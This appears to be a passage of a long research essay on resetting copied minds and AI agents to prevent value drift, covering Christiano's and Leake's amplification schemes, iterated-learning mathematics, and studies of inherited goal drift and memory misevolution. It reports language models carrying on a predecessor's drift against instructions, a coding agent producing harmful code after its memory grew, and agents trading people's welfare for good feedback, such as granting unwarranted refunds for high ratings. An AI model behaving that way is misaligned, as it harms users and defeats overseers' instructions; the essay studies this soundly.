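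The AI might, for instance, work out what would have happened if the file had contained a request for a mathematical description of human values. The imagined person spends the day on this and writes down some progress. The AI then imagines the same day again, with those notes in place of the original file, and continues until the person declares the job finished and writes down a formula. The AI's goal is to follow that formula. It doesn't have to simulate every day in full detail and can use guesses where they are good enough.

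This is a chain of resets. The person always wakes up on the same morning with the same memories, and knows about the earlier days only from the file. QACI bounds the interval for a different reason than Christiano does. It needs only one real day, because the AI uses the random data to identify which person and which moment the goal refers to, and is free to learn about that person in any other way. Since the day is already over when the AI starts, the AI cannot improve its score by manipulating the person.

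Leake suggested extensions such as a longer interval, many people, or parallel days whose results a later day would compare. Leake and Persson later wrote the scheme out as mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, and believed they had filled in most of the critical details.

Critics pointed out that accidents would eventually happen in a chain of millions of imagined days. The person might go for a walk and be hit by a truck, or spill coffee on the keyboard and send back nonsense that the AI mistakes for a formula. Leake proposed asking a thousand slightly different versions of each question and filtering out the garbled replies. A persuasive bad idea that spread from file to file would be harder to filter, since the person would sincerely recommend it to the next day's copy. Leake had no solution to this, but thought it unlikely enough that the plan was still promising.

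### Algebra in a day

Both schemes assume that enough short lives can add up to deep expertise. Yudkowsky doubted this. He imagined copies of a clever person who knows only arithmetic but could learn algebra by the end of a day. Each copy runs for a single day and then ends. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization. This method of training neural networks accounts for how the slope of the error changes from place to place, without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that fully describes those changes.

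Yudkowsky chose the example because no everyday comparison can replace the mathematics. Thinking of acceleration can help people grasp a second derivative, but it isn't enough to design a working algorithm. That requires understanding calculus, and these copies run out of time before they get past algebra. Yudkowsky thought the realistic starting point was copies of people with below-average intelligence, and he doubted that they would ever discover fire or invent the wheel.

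Christiano proposed to settle the matter by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, though Christiano expected that a system of this kind could do things that seemed even harder. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to name simpler tasks on which their predictions would differ. Programmers working in relay have since tried something similar on a small scale. Christiano agreed that amplification could never do better than letting the person think for as long as they liked, but thought that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

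Yudkowsky's second objection applies even if the copies succeed, because they could do so by blindly following rules. A large enough group of people passing symbols to one another can carry out any computer program, including one for an AI that understands calculus, without any of them needing to know what the program is for. Christiano had described the unsimplified system to Yudkowsky as people who live for a day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with no one holding a picture of the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who speaks only English but answers letters in Chinese by following a rulebook. The room as a whole might understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't.

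In the same way, decent people inside the bureaucracy could not steer it, because they can only act on their decency where they understand what is happening. Suppose the railway's tree of 40 engineers approves the signalling software. They all care about the passengers, but the engineer at the top has seen only three short answers, and the copy that read about the silent sensor does not know which trains depend on it. If a danger arises only from a combination of facts that different copies hold, no copy sees it, so none can act on their concern for the passengers. Letting the copies break the rules when something looks wrong would not help much, since they would not know what to look for.

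Christiano replied that the scheme did not assume that a system made of good parts must be good. On this view, a system goes wrong because some process inside it is searching hard for results that nobody wants. The plan was to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing one, and repeat. Christiano accepted that well-meaning copies could still set up a harmful search between them, and that the scheme would then have failed. The two also agreed on one form of this danger, in which a system much cleverer than its members and rewarded for winning their approval learns to manipulate them.

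This reply answers the claim that goodness cannot carry over from parts to whole, but it doesn't explain how to combine copies in ways that add ability without adding a search that no copy oversees. Christiano had noticed this difficulty in 2016, writing that a more guarded person would make HCH safer but less capable. Christiano thought the disagreement with Yudkowsky was ultimately about how far intellectual work can be divided. If a hard problem can be split into parts that a person can follow at every level, the copies can solve it and understand how they are doing it. Otherwise they must either give up or rely on something they don't understand.

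Yudkowsky was more comfortable with longer-lived copies. In his critique, he wrote that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano would ease the difficulty somewhat and could do good things, though it might still go wrong as a civilization. He was even willing to see Christiano or Shulman given enormous power, because he expected them to give it back later. In a long-lived civilization, some copies could study calculus for as many months as it took, and somebody would understand each important piece of work. But the copies' values would also have time to change during those months. Christiano's scheme could not use such copies anyway, because there were too few long examples.

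The two also discussed how exact the imitation would have to be. Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a good person would avoid many of the usual dangers of powerful AI, because it would have all of that person's properties and no others. A copy that was exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent would probably be fine too. A copy that merely seemed human to people who talked to it might not be safe, because it could differ in any way that they failed to notice. Exact imitation may also be harder than outperforming the person. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a great player than one whose style a scholar could not tell from that player's.

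Christiano agreed that exact imitation was implausible and said that the scheme did not depend on it. Stronger overseers would inspect the reasoning of weaker models, and other techniques would find the situations in which a model was likely to fail. Christiano considered both tasks hard. For human imitations, inexactness weakens the side effect described above, because a reset cannot correct an imitator that was inaccurate from the start.

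### Insight without written steps

Some expertise may be impossible to divide among copies because the expert cannot explain it. Alex Zhu, who had written a guide to Christiano's research, raised this problem with the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for his sudden insights. HCH relies on copies putting their reasoning into words and passing it on. Mathematicians have confirmed most of Ramanujan's results with written proofs, but Zhu saw no reason to think that explicit reasoning could have found those results in the first place.

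One reply was that Ramanujan's flashes of insight are exaggerated. He once heard a puzzle about house numbers and said at once that the answer was a continued fraction (a fraction nested inside a fraction, and so on). But the puzzle reduces to a well-known type of equation that mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions, and an experienced mathematician might see this within a minute. His famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as the sum of two cubes in two ways was not spontaneous either, because he had written it in a notebook years before. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he moved to Cambridge, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

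This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it does not obviously help short-lived copies. According to the same reply, Ramanujan was fast because he had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on such problems. A copy made from a snapshot of the mature Ramanujan would already have that practice. A one-day copy of a talented beginner could not acquire it in a day or get it from other beginners' notes. So the argument is strongest when a project needs an intuition that nobody had when the snapshot was made.

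Another participant suggested that HCH could study the intuitive mind from outside, work out why its methods succeed, and then reproduce them. But understanding an opaque process can take far more effort than running it, perhaps far more than HCH could manage. It may also require new theory. For example, to explain how a mathematician guesses which statements are worth trying to prove, the copies might first need a good account of how to reason about mathematical claims whose truth is still unknown.

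A third response was that HCH can use an intuition without explaining it if the intuition has a good record. If Ramanujan's guesses have held up whenever anyone checked, a copy can reasonably trust the next one. This is harder to justify for guesses that nobody can check, because a dishonest adviser might give true answers until people relied on it and then exploit their trust. Until then, its record would look exactly like an honest adviser's. One sceptic thought that someone who had seen such a record might still give nearly even odds that the adviser was reliable only where people could check. That matters little when the adviser is a copy of a person everyone has reason to trust, but it matters a great deal when the adviser is an AI system with unknown aims.

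### When the notes fill the day

Even where knowledge can be written down, somebody has to read it. Catch-up time is the part of a copy's life that it spends learning what earlier copies already knew. If a copy lives for *L* hours and needs *c* hours to catch up, the useful share of its life is 1 − *c*/*L*. For a life of eight hours, the share falls like this:

| Catch-up time | Useful time | Useful share |
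|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 hours | 87.5% |
| 2 hours | 6 hours | 75% |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 50% |
| 6 hours | 2 hours | 25% |
| 8 hours | none | 0% |

Writing notes also takes time. If each copy needs the last hour of its eight-hour day to update them, it has no time for useful work once catching up takes seven hours.

A steady catch-up time of two hours would take up a quarter of each copy's eight-hour day, which is bearable, but on many projects the notes keep growing. Suppose each useful hour of the railway's review adds notes that take every later copy 72 seconds to read, which is 2% of an hour. The first copy has nothing to read and does eight hours of useful work. The second spends nearly ten minutes reading. Each copy after that gets 2% less done than the one before, and by about the 35th copy, reading takes up half the day. The useful hours add up to 8 + 7.84 + 7.68 and so on. This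 sum never passes 400 (*L* divided by 0.02), so the 1,000-hour review would never finish, however many copies the railway ran.

Longer lives raise that ceiling in proportion. With 40-hour lives, it would be 2,000 hours, and 35 copies could complete the review. Better notes have the same effect. If each useful hour added only 18 seconds of reading, copies living eight hours could finish the review, but it would take 196 of them, and they would spend more than a third of their time catching up.

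Leake's file has the same problem on a larger scale. It holds a gigabyte, enough for roughly 170 million words of plain text. At 250 words a minute, reading a full file would take about 11,000 hours, or nearly 1,400 eight-hour days. The person would have to leave most of it unread and depend on a good index. Leake proposed that the file could also contain software to help the person find what they needed, which they would improve each day for use the next.

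HCH largely avoids growing notes, because each copy reads only its own question and the answers to the few questions it asks. Each copy's catch-up time could stay at, say, half an hour whether the tree held 40 copies or five billion. This works if the engineer asked about a silent sensor can answer without knowing the rest of the system. If the right answer depends on how a dozen other modules behave, the copy must either read about all of them or know which ones to ask about.

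In Yudkowsky's example, catching up takes longer than the copy lives. A copy that needs the whole day to learn algebra is already in the bottom row of the table, and it still has to learn calculus. Adding more copies would not help, and better notes would help only if they made calculus learnable in under a day. The operator would have to let the copies live longer, start them from a snapshot already trained in calculus, or find a way to divide the invention so that no copy needed calculus.

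## Whether drift passes through the notes copies leave each other

Handover notes can carry the effects of drift past a reset. Suppose four copies of the railway's engineer share the review, and the first grows fond of the programmers. In its last hours it sincerely writes that they are a careful team and that nobody needs to recheck the modules it has approved. The second copy starts from the snapshot without this fondness, but it has good reason to trust a note from someone with its own training and values, so it leaves those modules alone. The first copy's misplaced loyalty therefore still affects the review after the reset.

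The second copy still has the snapshot's values, so strictly speaking it has not drifted. It has a false belief, and it would recheck the modules if it learned why the note was so generous. This is easier to fix than a change of values, provided somebody checks for the error. Notes could also change values directly. If the first copy talked itself into thinking that an inspector owes more to colleagues than to strangers, and wrote down the argument, a second copy with the same mind might well find it convincing.

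Little drift can build up through the notes over three handovers. The designs with very short-lived copies need hundreds or thousands, and it is less clear how much drift would build up over that many.

### Attractors

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, considered whether drift could pass through messages in an idealised version of HCH, Christiano's tree of copies consulting copies. In this version, every copy is a perfect simulation of a person and lives for about two weeks. Steiner thought the messages might still settle into attractors. An attractor is a small fraction of the messages a copy could send, such that a copy that receives one message from this set will send another from it. For example, if very sad text makes the person write very sad text, one very sad message could make every later message sad.

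An attractor has to survive small errors. A pattern of flashing lights that brainwashed each reader into reproducing it would fail as soon as one copy got a detail wrong. A mood or a habit of thought is more robust, because a reader who receives a slightly garbled version will tend to restore it. Steiner therefore expected the most likely attractors to look like exaggerated human nature. A copy might adopt its predecessor's framing of a problem because it saw that framing first, or it might pass on a seductive conspiracy theory or a persuasive case for abandoning the project for something else.

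Some attractors might be good, since careful answers could encourage more careful answers. But Steiner worried that whatever lasted through a long chain would last partly because of people's psychological weaknesses, and only partly because it was right. A copy would be especially exposed if it asked the tree for arguments that might change its mind, because it would receive the ones that spread best.

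Steiner presented much of this as speculation. A tree is also harder to analyse than a simple chain, because each answer depends on much more than one earlier message. An earlier discussion of HCH had raised an extreme case, a "universal answer" that persuades everyone who reads it to return the same answer. Christiano responded that if a bad solution like this exists, somebody has to rule it out.

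Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, replied to Steiner that human research has the same problem. Researchers also build on what they thought last month, so if a reliable imitation of them would end up in a strange attractor, they probably would too. Steiner agreed that ordinary life has attractors but saw three differences: every copy in the tree has the same mind, a message holds far less than a person remembers from one day to the next, and each copy has to produce an answer, whereas people don't require one from themselves the next day. Steiner thought that identical minds would make attractors longer-lived, stranger and easier to fall into, and that the limited messages would push the results away from what people normally think.

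### A million iterations

Kosoy did not accept the last difference, because the copies can decide what counts as an answer. Someone could ask them for the most useful thoughts about AI alignment they can produce in *N* iterations. If *N* is 1, the copy spends its life thinking and writes down what it has at the end. If *N* is larger, it first asks the same question with *N* − 1 in place of *N*, studies the reply, and spends its remaining time improving on it.

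Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes nearly the same design and writes it as nested steps. If *H* is one short working life and *x* is the task, three lives in a row give

*H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, "init"))).

The innermost copy works first, starting from a blank answer. Each copy sees the task, the number of copies still to come, and the previous partial answer.

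Kosoy's example had a million iterations, which at two weeks each would add up to about 38,000 years of thought. Kosoy granted that learning earlier results from text takes longer than remembering them, but did not think it a serious problem if a copy needed one week to catch up and had another for progress. If two weeks proved too short, the iterations could be longer.

The recursion has another limit that Kosoy did not discuss. Suppose each copy adds one unit of understanding, but each handover loses 2% of the chain's accumulated understanding. Progress then levels off at 1/0.02 = 50 units, where each copy's new work only replaces what the last handover lost. The million iterations would achieve about as much as 50 copies who lost nothing. Cutting the loss to 0.2% would raise the limit to 500. Once there are more than a few hundred iterations, the quality of the notes matters far more than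 the number of iterations.

To address the problem of identical minds, Kosoy proposed imitating several people together, either as one group or as individuals who post on a shared forum. The group could include everyone who works on AI safety. Kosoy would not extend it to the whole world, because the imitation might then include the output of a hostile AI. A mixed group should be safer against attractors, since one person may reject a bad idea that has won over another.

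Steiner had already conceded that all three problems had fairly obvious solutions with actual human imitations, but expected more trouble from trained approximations to HCH, such as iterated amplification. Another participant thought that copies would fail more often from the weaknesses that make people bad at running giant bureaucracies than from contagious ideas.

### What identical learners converge to

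The mathematics of iterated learning gives a more exact answer for simple chains. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models how languages change when each generation learns from the one before. Each learner sees some data, forms a hypothesis about what produced it, and uses that hypothesis to produce data for the next learner. Copies that leave each other notes can form the same kind of chain.

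The learners are Bayesian and share the same prior, the probabilities they give the hypotheses before seeing any data. Each uses Bayes' rule to update the prior with its data, which gives its posterior. In the simplest version, each learner samples a hypothesis from its posterior, so a learner who thinks a hypothesis 30% likely adopts it 30% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the chance that the last learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

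The railway's engineer has always relied on a certain warning sign. Hypothesis H1 is that the sign is reliable on the new signalling system, and H2 is that it is meaningless there. In the snapshot, H1 has a probability of 0.9 and H2 has a probability of 0.1. One copy discovers that H2 is true. It can leave the next copy only a one-symbol note, "1" or "2", which matches the writer's view 80% of the time.

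If the next copy reads "2", its probability for H2 becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08/0.26 ≈ 0.308.

If it reads "1", the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02/0.74 ≈ 0.027.

The copy that made the discovery writes "2" with probability 0.8, so the next copy adopts H2 with probability 0.8 × 0.308 + 0.2 × 0.027 ≈ 0.25. The discovery is therefore lost after one handover about three times out of four.

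H2 can also appear by accident. When the writer holds H1, the next copy adopts H2 with probability 0.2 × 0.308 + 0.8 × 0.027 ≈ 0.083. For any chain that moves between two hypotheses in this way, the long-run share of copies holding H2 is the chance of gaining it divided by the sum of the chances of gaining and losing it:

0.083 / (0.083 + 0.748) ≈ 0.10.

This equals the prior. The chain converges to it quickly, because each handover shrinks the remaining gap to 1 − 0.083 − 0.748 ≈ 0.17 of its previous size. Over three handovers, the chance that a copy holds H2 falls from 100% to 25%, then 13%, then 10%.

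Whether this is good depends on what H2 is. If it is the first copy's mistaken view that the programmers' work needs no checking, and the snapshot would have given that view a 10% chance, the chain loses it just as fast. The chain resists drift and also loses surprising discoveries because every reader weighs the note against the snapshot's opinion, and the calculation is the same whichever hypothesis is true. If the snapshot's opinion is itself the problem, a long chain will keep returning to it.

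### Longer notes, and a look at the system

A one-symbol note is unrealistically short. The table below shows the chance that a copy still holds H2 if the note is longer, with each symbol independently right 80% of the time.

| Symbols in the note | After 1 handover | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 57% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 75% | 13% | 10% |
| 11 | 95% | 58% | 10% |
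| 21 | 99.5% | 95% | 64% |

Every row ends at 10% eventually, but with 21 symbols the chain needs more than 130 handovers to lose half of the difference. Longer notes preserve discoveries and mistakes equally well. A real project might finish long before the 130th handover. The railway's review has 99 handovers if the engineer restarts every day and three if each copy lives for 250 hours, so the theorem about where the chain finally settles may be little help in predicting where the review stops.

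The result also depends on how copies choose what to believe. If each copy adopts whichever hypothesis it considers more likely, it will never adopt H2 from a one-symbol note, because even after reading "2" it thinks H1 is more than twice as likely. The discovery is lost at the first handover, and no later copy recovers it. With a five-symbol note, copies that choose this way hold H2 only about 2.5% of the time in the long run, so the chain favors H1 more strongly than the snapshot does. Griffiths and Kalish found that for such learners the outcome depends on both the prior and how much information each learner passes on.

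The least realistic assumption, at least for engineering, is that copies learn only from notes. Suppose H2 is true and each copy also runs one quick check of the warning sign on the real system, with an 80% chance of getting the right answer. With one-symbol notes, the long-run share of copies holding H2 rises from 10% to about 24%, or to about 58% if each copy runs three checks. Almost all of the rise to 58% comes from the checks, since copies that ran three checks and received no note would hold H2 57% of the time. A good note would therefore explain how to repeat the check as well as give its result. This works for warning signs, but there is no equally quick check of whether an inspector has been too kind to the programmers.

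The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how Kosoy's mixed groups could behave. Suppose the engineer alternates with a colleague who initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely, again with one-symbol notes and no checks. In the long run, the engineer's copies hold H2 about 15% of the time, up from 10%, and the colleague's hold it about 37% of the time, down from 50%. Each pulls the other towards their own starting opinion. This helps when the colleague's opinion is closer to the truth, so a group needs people with different biases, though that doesn't guarantee the group is right.

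Steiner's attractors fall outside the Bayesian model, because a seductive idea influences readers through more than the evidence for it, but the formula for the long-run share still applies. Suppose an appealing mistake has a one-in-1,000 chance of arising at any handover, but once a copy holds it, the next copy has only a one-in-10,000 chance of dropping it. In the long run, about 91% of copies will hold the mistake (0.001/(0.001 + 0.0001)). The snapshot almost never produces the mistake unprompted, so tests of fresh copies would probably miss it.

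In this case, frequent resets do harm. The chance that the last copy on the 1,000-hour review holds the mistake is about 0.3% with 250-hour lives, 9% with ten-hour lives and 61% with one-hour lives. These figures assume every handover is equally risky. A one-hour copy has less time to invent a bad idea than a 250-hour copy, so the real difference might be smaller. But each reset adds another reader who must take the notes largely on trust.

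### Chains of people and of language models

Kalish (2007) tested the theory on people, who learned how one quantity depends on another from data that came from earlier participants. As predicted, the chains of learners settled on a result that reflected the biases people bring to such problems. In later experiments, people learned a language from one another in order to describe things, and the final structure of the language depended on those things as well as on the learners. The railway's copies would presumably behave more like the people in the later experiments, as long as they kept looking at the signalling system and not only at the notes.

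*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) applies the design to language models. Each model receives a text, produces a new one from it and passes that to the next model. If there is an attractor, chains that begin with very different texts should converge on texts with the same properties. Before starting a long project, an operator could likewise run many chains of copies from deliberately different notes and check whether the notes become more alike. A snapshot makes this fairly easy, since the operator can start as many chains as it has the computing power to run.

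Other experiments come closer to a copy that takes over a drifted predecessor's job. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had language models manage a simulated hedge fund with standing instructions to maximise profit, and used emails and news reports to press them to favour the environment instead. Profitable and green investments were mutually exclusive. The drift score ran from 0, when all the money was in stocks that fit the instructions, to 1, when it was all in the others.

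GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under this pressure, while the newer models showed only minor fluctuations over 30 steps. The researchers then had the newer models continue for ten more steps from the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, with instructions that still called for profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which had drifted on its own, generally moved further in the wrong direction. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. Most models varied a lot across the ten runs.

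In a harder version, the models had instructions to minimise emissions for the first 32 steps and then return to profit. GPT-4o-mini worked through those steps and ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to a score of 0 within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but did not sell the green stocks the fund already owned. A fresh copy of the engineer could easily make the same mistake by reviewing new modules strictly while letting a predecessor's approvals stand. Clearer instructions can help. GPT-5-mini recovered fully from the 30-step record only when its instructions explicitly included the fund's existing stocks in the budget it had to use.

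The successors in those tests were different models from the one that drifted. Menon and colleagues also had each model continue its own record. Each model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers changed its standing instructions to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted it, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. A successor that is the same model as its predecessor can therefore still inherit its drift, though it does not always do so.

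How well a model followed instructions in a simpler test poorly predicted whether it would continue drift inherited from another agent. When a user message directly contradicted the standing instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the instructions more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it readily continued inherited drift. This is a problem for Shulman's scheme of testing fresh copies and then trusting others from the same snapshot. Testers would also have to give some copies notes from a drifted predecessor and observe their behavior.

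The effect was much weaker when Menon and colleagues moved the test to a simulated emergency room, where models had instructions to treat insured patients first but faced pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B kept noticeably departing from its instructions after taking over from a drifted model. The researchers' main explanation was that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. Drift in these experiments means departing from instructions, which a decent person in that emergency room might do on purpose.

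The models inherited a complete record of what their predecessor did, which is much longer than most handover notes and much easier to imitate. Earlier work on the same simulation identified pattern-matching, the tendency to continue whatever came before, as a main cause of drift. A learned imitator built on a language model could easily share that weakness. A brain emulation would presumably read a predecessor's record as a person would, with some ability to notice that the predecessor had gone wrong.

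### Memory that keeps what worked

Some AI agents write notes for later use. An agent may store the episodes that earned good feedback and look up similar ones to guide new decisions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) calls what can go wrong in this process "memory misevolution". Unlike iterated learning, this process keeps the notes that somebody rewarded, which may not be the ones that served the agent's purpose.

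Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent whose underlying model stayed fixed while its memory grew. This is about as close as current software comes to a fixed snapshot with handover notes. The agent spent three rounds on a standard set of software repair tasks and drew strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in view. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Resetting the model would not have reversed this, because only the memory had changed.

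In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a new request and a history of past actions with the feedback they had earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had earned good feedback over the one that served the people involved. In one case, reassurance had earned good feedback, and the agent recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe answer. The researchers built a tempting shortcut into these histories, so the figures show how much notes can sway a model but don't measure how often ordinary notes would.

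In another test, a customer service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated rounds and was tested every ten. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. The logs showed that at some point after round 50 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded from that one episode that refunds earn high ratings. An engineer's notes could go wrong in the same way if one copy approved a module without checking it properly, the programmers thanked it warmly, and it recorded the approach as a success.

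Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were only for reference and that they must decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe answers in cases with tempting histories fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither rate returned to its level without memory. The models were mostly from 2025, and newer ones may handle their notes better, but an instruction to be sceptical is probably too weak a defence for a project that depends on its notes.

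An operator could also reset the notes. The customer service agent's logs show roughly when it went wrong, so restoring its memory from round 50 would have removed the false lesson, along with whatever it had properly learned since. This requires saved versions of the notes and someone who notices the change in behaviour. If the copies themselves have to notice it, they will already have read the notes, which may affect their judgment.

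## Frozen values and the treatment of discarded copies

Even if an operator could keep drift out of the handover notes, some people would still object to resets. People sometimes improve their values as they learn, and a reset undoes those improvements along with any drift. It also ends a copy that may have wanted to go on living.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that frequent resets would suppress changes that come from reflection, and that they would raise severe ethical problems if anyone applied them to human minds.

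### A copy that gives up meat

Suppose a food charity copies one of its trustees, who has always eaten meat, and has the copy study livestock farming for a subjective year. The copy becomes a vegetarian and recommends that the charity stop buying meat. A fresh copy from the snapshot would see nothing wrong with meat. Before resetting the copy, the charity would like to know whether the reset would undo drift or erase a discovery.

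Forethought says that the answer depends on the original goal, and describes three signs that a better-informed copy has drifted. One is that the copy contradicts values the original stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice the contradiction. If the trustee had written that people may always eat animals and that no evidence could change this, the vegetarian copy has plainly drifted. If the trustee had written only that nobody should make animals suffer without a good reason, the copy may be applying that principle to facts the trustee didn't know. Few people state their views on meat, or on most things, clearly enough for this sign to show whether a copy has drifted.

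Another sign of drift is that a less-informed copy objects. The charity could start a fresh copy and give it a short, faithful summary of what the vegetarian copy now wants, or of how it reasoned. If the fresh copy is confident that the vegetarian copy has broken a rule the fresh copy never wanted broken, that counts as drift. Suppose the fresh copy reads that a year of evidence about pain in pigs convinced the vegetarian copy that the charity was paying for a great deal of suffering. It might be surprised but accept this. But it might be horrified to read, in an equally faithful summary, that the vegetarian copy would now let a few people go hungry to spare a large number of chickens.

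Forethought suggests having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed copy object. That gives the charity a good chance of catching a copy that has stopped caring about people. It would also flag many changes worth keeping, because the fresh copy hears the conclusion without the year of evidence behind it. For example, a fresh copy of an eighteenth-century slaveholder would probably reject a faithful summary of the case for abolition. Forethought would also let the less-informed copy question the other about its reasoning. This helps, but the more the fresh copy learns this way, the less its judgment represents the original's.

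The remaining sign is that the conclusion depends on something the copies think should be irrelevant, such as the order in which they read the arguments. The charity could give twenty copies the same year of reading, starting half on slaughterhouses and half on the families who live by raising animals. The copies can run side by side, so at 100 times human speed this takes less than four days. If nearly all of them become vegetarians, the reading order is not the cause. If only the copies that started with slaughterhouses do, the charity has reason to distrust what both groups concluded. Forethought expects such comparisons to remove some of the arbitrariness but not all of it.

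Agreement among the twenty copies would not prove them right, because they would all share any sentimental streak in the trustee, which could sway them whatever order they read in. The snapshot might also fail this test. The trustee may eat meat only because their parents did, which is no better a reason than the order of a reading list.

An institution that feared drift more than error could avoid the whole question. Forethought suggests it might settle for a safe but inferior decision, build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it from later copies, or give up philosophy altogether. For the charity, this would mean never letting another copy read about slaughterhouses. Such a policy could indefinitely preserve even values that would prove incoherent on reflection. Forethought also considers the possibility that institutions that kept reflecting would all end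 up behaving in much the same way, as they might if there are moral truths to discover. Strict resets would then only keep copies from conclusions they would all have reached eventually.

Forethought seems to prefer something in between. It thinks it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all changes except those from a few sources the institution has endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. A reset erases endorsed and unendorsed changes alike, so the institution needs another way to adopt the endorsed ones. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines people making fast, temporary copies of themselves to study a philosophical question in depth and report their findings to the original. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that earlier saved states of a mind could approve or veto later changes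 to it after observing their effects.

Under that arrangement, the fresh trustee could watch how the vegetarian copy treats people, which is harder to slant than a written summary, and the charity could take a new snapshot to save any change the trustee approved. But whichever copy knows least would still make the decision, and it would probably never approve some good changes.

### Guards who never change their minds

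A reset that erases a change of heart is most dangerous when the copy works for a tyrant. Forethought observes that many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces launched a coup, or allowed one they could have stopped. The police force of short-lived copies that Shulman describes would be very unlikely to do either. A guard might come to sympathise with protesters after a month on the streets, but each copy would be replaced before then by one with the original loyalty.

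Rulers also die, and their successors often want something different. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. An emulated ruler would need no successor. This may matter less than it seems. Forethought also cites an analysis by the philosopher Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Dictators usually lose power for other reasons before they die of old age, though disloyal guards are one of those reasons.

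Karnofsky describes a more thorough version, in which an entire community lives in a virtual environment. Whoever controls the software could program it to reset the community, including the people, to an earlier state whenever someone new took power or a different religion became dominant. Citizens who had just overthrown their ruler would then have no memory of the revolution. Outsiders could still destroy or hack the server, but after a long period of space settlement it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to. Shulman classifies a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk, meaning something that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

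The usual reply is that the same methods could protect freedom. Shulman thought copied officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution, and Karnofsky thinks resets could ensure that no dictator ever takes power. Bostrom and Shulman mention exact copies committed to enforcing minority rights or the renunciation of war, though their list also includes tyrannical rule. Forethought adds that some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently. Without it, a free society might last for centuries and then fall to a regime that could make itself permanent.

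This is a good argument for making some things hard to change, but freezing a whole constitution would be reckless. Copies that enforced the US constitution exactly as it stood in 1789 would still be returning escaped slaves to their owners. The liberal version is more attractive if only the enforcers are reset, while citizens keep learning and can amend the rules. Even then, whoever controls the enforcers' snapshot could replace it with one loyal to themselves. Bostrom and Shulman would therefore put AI police and military forces under the joint control of several groups in society and take active measures against coups. They also warn against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them.

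### What a copy loses

Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Resets might prevent the first problem but cause the second. Forethought leaves the question open, partly because people might be able to design new kinds of AI that resets don't harm. That won't help with a brain emulation, which would presumably feel much the same about being ended as the person it was copied from.

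Whether an emulation feels anything is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently faithful one would be conscious. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, and recommended assuming that it might. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how to treat virtual animals. Sandberg's example is that if it is cruel to pinch a real mouse's tail, pinching an emulated mouse's tail shows the same cruel impulse.

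It is harder to judge whether learned imitators feel anything, because a model trained on the writings of someone who feared death would produce text expressing a fear of deletion either way.

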